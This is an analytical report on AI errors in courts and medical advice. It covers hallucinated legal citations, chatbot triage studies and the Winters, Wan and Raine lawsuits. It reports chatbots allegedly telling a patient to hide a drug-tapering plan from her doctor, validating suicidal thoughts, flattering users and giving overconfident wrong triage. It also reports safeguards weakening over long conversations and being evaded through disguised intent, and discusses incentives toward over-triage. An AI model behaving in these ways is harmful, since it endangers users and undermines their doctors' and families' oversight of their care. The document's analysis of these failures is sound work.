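Fake citations are much more common in court than fake witnesses. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has tracked fake citations since April 2025 in a public list called *AI Hallucination Cases*. The list includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

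The list had about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It reached 1,455 in May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. By 23 November it had 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

The total more than tripled in eleven months, but the number of new cases each quarter has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks or so of the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

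The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because decisions can take months to reach the list. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 1,390 of the 2,334 cases are from 2026 and 944 are from earlier years. That is 232 more than the list contained at the end of December, so Charlotin must have added many older decisions after that. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

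The total and quarterly counts can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepared with AI or how many of those contained errors. The use of AI has certainly grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in four state courts. Signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County in 2026. This measurement is shaky too, since one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings.

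Fake citations have also become easier to detect, because judges now know what to look for and anyone can look up a suspicious case for free. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that checks all the citations in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million. Charlotin's list includes only fake citations that someone noticed, so better detection adds cases to it even if the filings themselves are no worse.

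Some errors are also easier to notice than others. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes five kinds of faulty citation. A database lookup can catch two (a case that does not exist, and a citation that leads to a different case from the one named). Catching the other three (a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a real case that does not support the argument) requires the text of the decision. Hicks describes other errors that no citation check would reveal. In tests by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up.

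Charlotin attributes the recent decline largely to better AI models and tools, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem in the courts: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He is probably right that models improved, since hallucination cases fell while AI use seems to have been rising. But they would also have fallen if errors had shifted from invented cases to subtler mistakes that courts miss more often.

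Most people on the list have no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US cases in October, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The count does not show that people without lawyers make more errors per filing, because nobody knows how many of them use AI.

People who represent themselves in court have the most to gain from AI. Hicks notes that they often turn to it because they cannot get a lawyer, and *Pro Se Automation* found that self-represented cases rose from a long-run average of 11% of federal cases to 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. If AI caused part of that rise, some people may have brought good claims they would otherwise have dropped. But filing fake citations can have serious consequences. In a 2023 case on Charlotin's list, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered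 them to pay the other side's legal costs.

### Why checking declines as errors become rarer

Aarons could have compared the summary with the transcript and knew he should have. Automation bias makes such lapses likely even among people who know that AI makes errors.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who got unaltered recommendations.

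The experiment was small, and the gap reflects more than automation bias, because the doctors with planted errors also did not get good advice in three cases. Separating the two effects would require a third group with no AI. Still, 20 hours of training did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice, so it is less surprising that Aarons' courses did not protect him.

Sometimes people skip a check because they think the software has already done it. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who wrongly believed that her AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. Non-existent authorities appeared in eight court filings.

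Better models make the problem harder in one respect, because rarer errors take longer to find. Suppose a lawyer needs three minutes to check one statement against the record. If 17% of the statements are wrong, she finds an error every 18 minutes on average. At an error rate of 1%, she finds one every five hours, and at 0.1%, one every 50 hours. At the lowest rate, she has a 90% chance of checking 100 statements and finding no errors, and she might then reasonably conclude that the tool can be trusted.

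If she then checks less, a more accurate tool can lead to a worse brief. If one tool gets 5% of statements wrong, and she checks 90% of the statements and corrects every error she finds, errors remain in 0.5% of them. If another tool gets only 1% wrong, so she checks only 20%, errors remain in 0.8%.

She also has less at stake than her client. If her time is worth $300 an hour, a check costs $15. If the court catches every error and fines her $5,000 for each, checking saves her money only when the error rate is above 0.3%. If an error would do the client $1 million in harm, checking is worthwhile for the client at any rate above 0.0015%. Between those two rates, the lawyer saves money by skipping checks that the client needs. This is a small version of the moral hazard that Saeri and colleagues found across AI risks. The threat of suspension narrows the gap, because losing a licence costs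 a lawyer far more than $5,000.

Automatic checks would help with the simpler errors, since software checks just as thoroughly after 1,000 correct names. The lawyer could then spend her time reading the passages that matter most to the appeal. But she would need to know exactly what the software had checked, which is where the State Farm lawyer went wrong.

### Blaming the lawyer

The New Mexico court penalised only Aarons. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for the failures of automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish wrote that a human operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and its makers, even when the operator had little control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France Flight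 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and had minutes to work out what was wrong.

On this view, punishing individual lawyers does not remove the cause of the errors. Any lawyer with a long transcript and a deadline will be tempted to rely on a fluent summary, and the tool's maker can predict that some will.

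The justices said that checking is the lawyer's job. "It's the duty of the lawyer to confirm the facts of the law," Justice David K. Thomson said at the hearing. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it, whether a junior colleague or a chatbot drafted it. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to keep up with the risks of the technology they use and forbid false statements to a court.

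This answer is convincing in Aarons's case. Unlike the Air France pilots, he chose the tool, had the transcript and could have taken days to check the tool's output against it. Elish's argument is stronger for a person without a lawyer, who has no legal training and may not know where to look up a case. It may also apply in part to the State Farm lawyer, depending on what the vendor led her to believe about its product.

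Aarons' fault also doesn't settle whether anyone else was at fault. The maker of a summarising tool could make checking much quicker by having the tool attach a page reference to every piece of testimony. The New Mexico court did not have to decide the separate question of whether a company must pay when it has warned of errors.

Courts also cannot count on the next person to catch an error that the first one missed. In Georgia, a prosecutor filed a brief citing cases that did not exist, and a trial judge used it to deny a convicted murderer a new trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). The judge's own order contained fictitious or misattributed citations, Reuters reported in *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026). In May 2026 the state's Supreme Court threw out that order, sent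 the case back and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

The defendant in Georgia had no say in how the prosecutor prepared her brief, and Sandoval had little more say over his own lawyer's. He had no professional duty to verify it and no realistic chance to do so. He had presumably sat through his trial, so he might have noticed that no Officer Amarillo testified, but he had no reason to suspect that the brief contained invented witnesses. Even after the court found the problem, Aarons spoke only to Sandoval's family and did not mention ChatGPT. "I just said there was a problem with a brief that I filed," he told the justices. Bot Mutiny quotes the remark from the news site 404 Media.

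New Mexico judges are drafting AI guidelines for lawyers, court staff and people who represent themselves, News From The States reports. If a rule had required lawyers to tell clients when AI drafted a brief, and to give them a copy before filing it, Sandoval would have had a chance to spot the invented witnesses.

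## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache usually has no medical training and no equivalent of the transcript that a lawyer can use to check a chatbot's summary of a trial. In a 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which cites the poll, also describes a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly one in five involved a person's own symptoms or condition, and questions about personal symptoms were more common in the evening and at night.

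Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care and what kind. Under-triage is rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage is rating it as more urgent. A missed emergency is a false negative, while a false positive can lead to a needless trip to hospital.

### An experiment with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that a patient should consider. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient. Each participant chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical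 conditions on which they based the choice.

The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When the models received the full text of the scenarios, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better than the chatbot users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, that ratio means about 47% of the control group did.

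On their own, the models picked the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group. Random guessing would have given 20%. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were. People using the chatbots therefore chose about as well as people using ordinary methods, but had a worse idea of what might be wrong.

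The participants were paid £2.25 each to act a part. They had no pain or fear to distract them, but also less reason to persist until they got a good answer. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The comparison with web search is also dated, because AI summaries were still uncommon in search results then.

### Where the information was lost

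Information was lost both when participants described the scenario to the models and when they used the models' replies. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, or about 69% on average, which was 26 percentage points lower than when they were given the full scenario. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 34 points, so the larger loss came after the models had mentioned one.

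To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones scenario never gave the location, severity or frequency of the pain, all of which could have pointed to the diagnosis. Patients often don't know which details matter, so doctors ask about them.

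Participants had trouble picking the right suggestion from the models' answers. The models named 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. One participant explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models also made mistakes that participants had not caused. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number.

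In the most striking example, two people with the same scenario, a bleed on the surface of the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage), told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly advised the first to seek emergency care but told the second to lie down in a dark room. Only the first person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. That is a warning sign of a bleed, so GPT-4o was right to treat it as important, and the difference in advice may not be simple brittleness. But the doctors' list for this scenario also included meningitis, which could explain the other three symptoms without a sudden start. GPT-4o should therefore have asked the second person how the headache began, or sent them to a doctor anyway.

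A company could have run the usual tests on its chatbot in good faith and had little warning of these failures. Bean and colleagues selected 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores on a scenario did not predict how real people would do on it. Not knowing about this limit is harder to excuse after February 2026, because the remedy that Bean and colleagues recommend, testing with real users before release, is within any large developer's means.

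### Chatbots that interview the patient

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) offers an explanation for the first loss. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text but not to identify missing information. Later training then rewards answers that people find helpful. On this account, a model will tend to answer the message as written, even if a doctor would first want to know more.

Chatbots can be designed to interview users about their symptoms, though many may not do so by default. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google experiment in which 13,917 Fitbit app users discussed their real symptoms with one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these used the standard questions that medical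 students learn, and the other two made up their own.

About 1,200 participants later reported a diagnosis from a clinician. For 517 of them, clinicians judged whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included the right diagnosis. On average, the interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Versions that asked standard questions were right 77.5% of the time, and those that asked their own questions were right 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than lists that independent clinicians made from the same conversations, though these clinicians could not ask questions.

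The experiment used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was well behind the best models when the study ended in April 2026. The improvement came from instructions, which any maker or deployer can write. If a chatbot fails to ask whether symptoms started suddenly, its maker could therefore reduce that limit without waiting for a better model.

But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the user concluded from it. In the Oxford experiment, more information was lost after the model made its suggestions, and a better interview does not prevent that. The Google study also had no comparison group without AI, so it cannot show whether people were better off with the chatbot than with a web search. Participants reported the diagnoses themselves, and those who never saw a clinician had none to report.

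### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their medical records and get personalised advice. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, published the first independent safety test of it in February. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they wrote 60 scenarios across 21 medical specialties and had three doctors judge how urgent each one was. The researchers ran each scenario in 16 versions, for a total of 960 interactions, varying things such as the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance.

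Researchers found that ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of emergency cases. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. Its alerts about a suicide helpline appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm.

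The 52% figure rests on only four of the 60 scenarios, according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which examined the released data. These were the only scenarios for which the emergency department was the single accepted answer. Two describe the same asthma attack, with and without test results, and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each scenario had 16 versions, making 64 answers, of which 33 recommended care that was not urgent enough. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma cases in 28 of 32 answers (88%) and the diabetes cases in 5 of 32 (16%), so the combined figure is weak evidence of how it handles emergencies in general.

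Fraile Navarro and colleagues also questioned the format of the prompts, which forced the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now), and did not let it ask questions. In their first experiment, with five models and scenarios of their own, the format seemed to make a large difference. Given an asthma case 25 times in each format, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose D, but it recommended emergency care every time when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times out of 25 when choosing a letter and all 25 times in its own words. Two Claude models got every answer right in both formats.

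An earlier version of the paper concluded that the format caused the failure. Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran the Mount Sinai scenarios themselves on six models, and the results contradicted that conclusion. The table shows the share of answers that matched the accepted level of urgency across all 60 scenarios, and the share of answers on the four emergencies that under-triaged the patient.

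| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right level, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Requiring a letter answer made the models look safer on these scenarios, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues have narrowed their claim and now argue only that the measured rate depends heavily on the format. The difference comes partly from how free-text answers were scored. In the diabetes case without test results, the models typically recommended checking blood sugar and ketones at once, getting seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The two language models used as judges often scored this advice as C,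 meaning see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. None of the free-text answers on the four emergencies scored lower than C.

About 60% of the models' free-text answers depended on something the patient had to check or report, such as a meter reading. Whether such an answer is a failure depends on the patient. A clear-headed patient with a meter can follow it and could report the reading in the next message, which a test of single replies leaves out. The Oxford participants often failed to pick out the important part of a reply, so a conditional plan may work less well for frightened people than its wording suggests.

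The asthma case without test results was different because most answers to it fell short of "emergency department now" in every format. Doctors disagree about how urgent this case was. The Mount Sinai doctors labelled it an emergency, but the doctor who checked the replication did not think that a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses had to go to the emergency department immediately.

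The 52% is therefore not the chance that a person with an emergency will be advised to wait. Neither is the 17%, because it comes from the same four scenarios and from models tested outside the ChatGPT Health product. The dispute over formats does not affect the finding about suicide alerts.

### High confidence in the answers that were wrong

People could use a chatbot's advice more safely if the chatbot stated lower confidence when it was likely to be wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 chatbots, nearly all released between March 2025 and March 2026, on 112 written psychiatric cases with four levels of urgency. The study asked for a confidence rating with every answer.

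The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the answers came from a small set of cases. When the researchers instead defined an emergency as a case that at least 75% of clinicians rated as one, the chatbots missed 8.1%. In all 23 missed emergencies, the chatbots advised getting an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly, but gave the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason not to call it an emergency.

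The chatbots were clearly overconfident, which made their confidence ratings almost useless. They rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. Fewer than 100 answers came without a high rating, so even if all of those were wrong, about 700 of the 786 wrong answers still came with high confidence. A warning that appears only when confidence is low would not have appeared for any of the missed emergencies.

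Nearly all the wrong answers (97.1%) were too urgent, so the errors mostly waste time and cause worry. About 61% of the non-emergency messages got a more urgent rating than they should have. The test was also easier than real life in one way, because the messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the decision, whereas a person in crisis may write two lines. Weilnhammer and colleagues call for further tests in which the chatbot has to get the information through conversation.

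Newer models were not consistently better at catching emergencies. In four comparisons of an older and a newer chatbot from the same family, the newer one caught more emergencies in two, the same share in one and fewer in one. The one that caught fewer was Google's Gemini Pro, whose overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points while the share of emergencies it caught fell by 3.6 points. A model can become more accurate overall and still miss more emergencies if it gives fewer false alarms.

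### Missed emergencies and needless visits

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their symptoms and 10 of them have an emergency. At one threshold for recommending the emergency department, the chatbot catches 90% of the emergencies but also recommends the department to 20% of the other 990 people. At a lower threshold, it catches 99% of the emergencies but recommends the department to 50% of the people without one.

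| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 9 | 9.9 |
| Emergencies missed | 1 | 0.1 |
| People sent needlessly | 198 | 495 |
| Share of those sent who have an emergency | 4.3% | 2.0% |

For every 1,000 people who ask, the lower threshold misses 0.1 emergencies on average and sends 297 more people to hospital needlessly than the higher one. It also catches 0.9 more emergencies, so there are 330 needless visits for each extra emergency caught. The lower threshold is better only if missing an emergency is more than 330 times as bad as a needless visit. That seems clearly true for a brain haemorrhage, but it may not be for an emergency in which a day's delay rarely does lasting harm.

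Most alarms are false at either threshold because few of the people asking have an emergency. Even at the higher threshold, about 96 of every 100 people sent to hospital do not have one. Some of them will remember this and stay at home next time, so a threshold that is too low can also cause missed emergencies.

OpenAI has said that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). If a fifth of them ask about their own symptoms, as in the Copilot study, that is 8 million people. With the same mix of cases, the higher threshold would miss 8,000 emergencies a day and send about 1.6 million people to hospital needlessly, while the lower one would miss 800 and send about 4 million. The error rates and the share of emergencies are invented, and many people would ignore the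 advice, so these figures show only how much the results depend on the threshold.

The two kinds of error harm different people. A missed emergency harms one patient severely. Needless visits take up patients' time, often leave them with a large bill in countries such as the US, and lengthen the wait for people in the emergency department who never used a chatbot. Neither error directly harms the chatbot's maker unless somebody sues, and people are more likely to sue over a missed emergency than over a needless visit. Bean and colleagues point out that developers may therefore have an incentive to make chatbots overly cautious. They found no significant sign of excessive caution in 2024, but the psychiatric test in 2026 showed a strong tendency to over-triage.

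Asking for more information can reduce both missed emergencies and needless hospital visits, whereas changing the threshold for sending people to hospital reduces one at the expense of the other. For example, asking how a headache started helps to distinguish a brain bleed from a migraine. A chatbot can also suggest steps between staying at home and going to hospital, such as phoning a nurse or seeing a doctor the same day. The trade-off remains even with both measures, because some emergencies will look like minor complaints whatever the patient says.

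### What people gain, and what a diagnosis contest can show

Someone who could see a doctor within an hour has little need to accept these risks, but many people ask chatbots at night, live far from a clinic or cannot pay for a visit. Older online symptom checkers, which match answers to a fixed list of questions, are a poor substitute. Breda and colleagues cite research that puts their diagnostic accuracy at 20% to 40%. The Mount Sinai researchers criticize AI health tools but do not advise people to give them up. They advise seeking care directly for worrying symptoms such as chest pain or shortness of breath.

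The Oxford experiment compared chatbots with what people would otherwise have used, which is the right comparison for most of these users. It found no benefit from the 2024 models, but it measured only whether people could name a condition and choose a level of care. A chatbot may also help someone understand a test result or prepare questions for an appointment, and even an imperfect answer may help a person who would otherwise have looked up nothing.

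The evidence that AI can diagnose well has meanwhile grown stronger. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science in which its system, MAI-DxO, beat generalist physicians on simulated cases where both had to ask questions and order tests before reaching a diagnosis.

These results make it much harder to argue that AI lacks the medical knowledge or reasoning to help, but they do not establish how lay users fare. In the study, the system chose the questions and tests, and the simulated case supplied the findings. At home, a patient has to notice a symptom, decide whether to mention it and describe it. A chatbot cannot order a blood test or a scan, or make the patient go to hospital. The study also compared the system with physicians, whom most people cannot consult at midnight.

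The models in the Oxford experiment were already right about 95% of the time when they had the whole case, so better diagnosis could have raised that figure by at most about five points. Most of the failures came from the exchange with the user, and tests with simulated patients did not reproduce them. MAI-DxO's ability to choose good questions should help with the first part of that exchange, as interviewing did in Google's study. To find out whether it helps people make better decisions, researchers would have to give it to members of the public and score what they do against what a group using ordinary methods does.

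### The Winters and Wan lawsuits

Two lawsuits from 2026 allege that ChatGPT's medical advice did serious harm. Both concern GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford experiment.

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July. He alleges that when he had recurrent dizzy spells in 2025, ChatGPT advised him to stay at home and limit his movement. He says that when he asked about tenderness in his groin, it answered that this was probably not dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs caused by blood clots, which nearly killed him. According to the lawsuit, doctors said that his lack of movement had probably caused it. ARY News reports that Winters wants damages, a court order to make ChatGPT end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help, and a pause in the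 rollout of ChatGPT Health until outsiders have audited its safety.

Pulmonary embolism was one of the ten Oxford scenarios, and GPT-4o, when tested without human users, named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases across all ten. If Winters' account is accurate, the model probably had the knowledge to recognise the danger. The dispute would then be about what he told it, what it failed to ask, and what it recommended.

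Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, had controlled her epilepsy for years with the drug lamotrigine. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) reports that she learned she was losing her job and feared that problems with her memory and speech would make it hard to find another. She asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose. Her family alleges that it wrote a schedule to take her off the drug in about 25 days and later sped it up. They also allege that it described her seizures and other symptoms as part of recovery, and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. She died on 12 February, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

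Wan's parents sued OpenAI in a California state court in October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence. Winters makes the same accusation, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

In response to the Winters lawsuit, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it in place of medical care. He also said that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem and could keep people from useful tools. His point about causes has some force, because to win, the plaintiffs will probably have to show that better advice would have changed what happened. A chat log alone cannot prove that Winters would otherwise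 have seen a doctor or that Wan would have kept taking her medication.

From the logs, Wan appears to have had doubts and looked for reassurance. WPXI reports that The New York Times counted at least 158 times when she asked ChatGPT about concerns with coming off the drug. It sometimes told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but most of the time it did not. Winters alleges that early replies advised him to see a professional and that this advice later stopped, which fits a wider pattern of safeguards weakening in long conversations. A user who sees the right warning once, then many replies without it, has little reason to trust the warning over the other replies.

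Wan's family also argues that OpenAI gave ChatGPT a hard limit on copyright but let users override its medical guidance, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). A hard limit on writing schedules for stopping anti-seizure drugs would still let ChatGPT explain side effects or help someone ask a doctor for a different drug. But some patients who cannot reach a doctor might then stop the drug all at once, which can trigger seizures, so a refusal would have to come with a clear warning not to do that.

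## Chatbot safeguards that weaken in long conversations

On 26 August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of ChatGPT correctly suggesting a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent. After many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued the company.

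### The Raine case

Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and was soon confiding in it. According to a summary by the family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and gave him instructions and encouragement that contributed to his death.

Fortune (2025) reports that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. ChatGPT's count may include replies that urged him to call a crisis line, so it doesn't show by itself that the replies were harmful. OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content. If the family is right that the company did nothing about these, the conversations continued even though its software had detected the danger.

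In its answer to the court, OpenAI said that Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said that he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that OpenAI claims he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company says that the complaint quotes selected parts of the chats that need more context.

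Much of what both sides say could be true, because ChatGPT could have directed Raine to help more than 100 times and given harmful answers at other times. OpenAI described this kind of failure in August. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to establish whether better answers would have saved him, but they do not excuse harmful ones, since the safeguards exist for people who have such thoughts.

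No trial has settled the matter. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. By August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe four more private suits from October that the lawyers expect to join the group. Eight state attorneys general sued separately that week. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

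### How earlier messages shape later answers

A language model writes each reply by continuing the text so far, which includes the company's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. At the first message, that text is little more than the instructions and one question, but by the 200th, nearly all of it is the conversation.

OpenAI says that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer, but it doesn't explain exactly how. One likely cause is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before. If ChatGPT's earlier replies treated a false belief as true, its later replies are more likely to do the same. If a user got past a refusal by saying that a question was for a story, that explanation stays in the conversation and can get later questions answered too.

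Early messages can also have too little influence. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it may no longer have access to the start of a very long conversation. If the user mentioned being in danger there, a later request may look harmless. The same can happen when someone mentions suicidal thoughts in one chat and opens a new one the next day.

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, adds to the problem. It occurs partly because developers train models to give answers that people like, and people often like agreement. One flattering reply may do little harm, but it becomes part of the text that shapes the next reply, and it may encourage the user to state their belief more strongly. OpenAI describes someone who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. A chatbot that responds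 as if this were play and asks curious questions could reinforce the belief.

Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", Fortune (2025) reports. If the plaintiffs can prove this, OpenAI knew about this limit before these users encountered it. In its August statement, OpenAI said only that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, without saying when.

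### Why tests miss the decline

OpenAI says that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges". A long conversation is therefore a case of distribution shift. A developer who grades single replies to single messages tests only the start of a conversation, where the safeguards are strongest. The independent psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues in 2026 also used only replies to one long message, so its results are a poor guide to the 200th reply in a conversation.

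If each chatbot reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad reply in 200 is 18%. If the failure rate starts at 0.1% but rises by 0.1 percentage points after every 50 replies, that chance is 39%. A test of only the first 50 replies would miss the increase.

Developers cannot test every possible long conversation. If a user can respond in ten different ways at each turn, there are 10 × 10 = 100 paths after two turns and 10^20 after twenty. At a million paths a second, a developer would need about three million years to test them all. Real users have many more than ten possible replies, and their conversations often run well past twenty turns.

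Developers cannot test every path a conversation might take, but they can test a sample. If they run 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. This works only if the sample resembles the conversations that people in crisis actually have, and a rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 1,000 failures in a million such conversations. Sampling cannot guarantee that a chatbot is safe, but developers are still responsible for testing the kinds of long conversation they already know to be dangerous.

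A program that monitors live conversations avoids part of this problem because it has to assess only the conversation a user is actually having. OpenAI's systems had apparently assessed Raine's conversations this way.

### OpenAI's measurements

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress and reports tests of how OpenAI's models respond to them. The table combines its figures. "Compliance" is the share of responses in difficult test conversations that automated graders judged to meet OpenAI's own definition of good behaviour.

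| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Compliance, August GPT-5 | Compliance, October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

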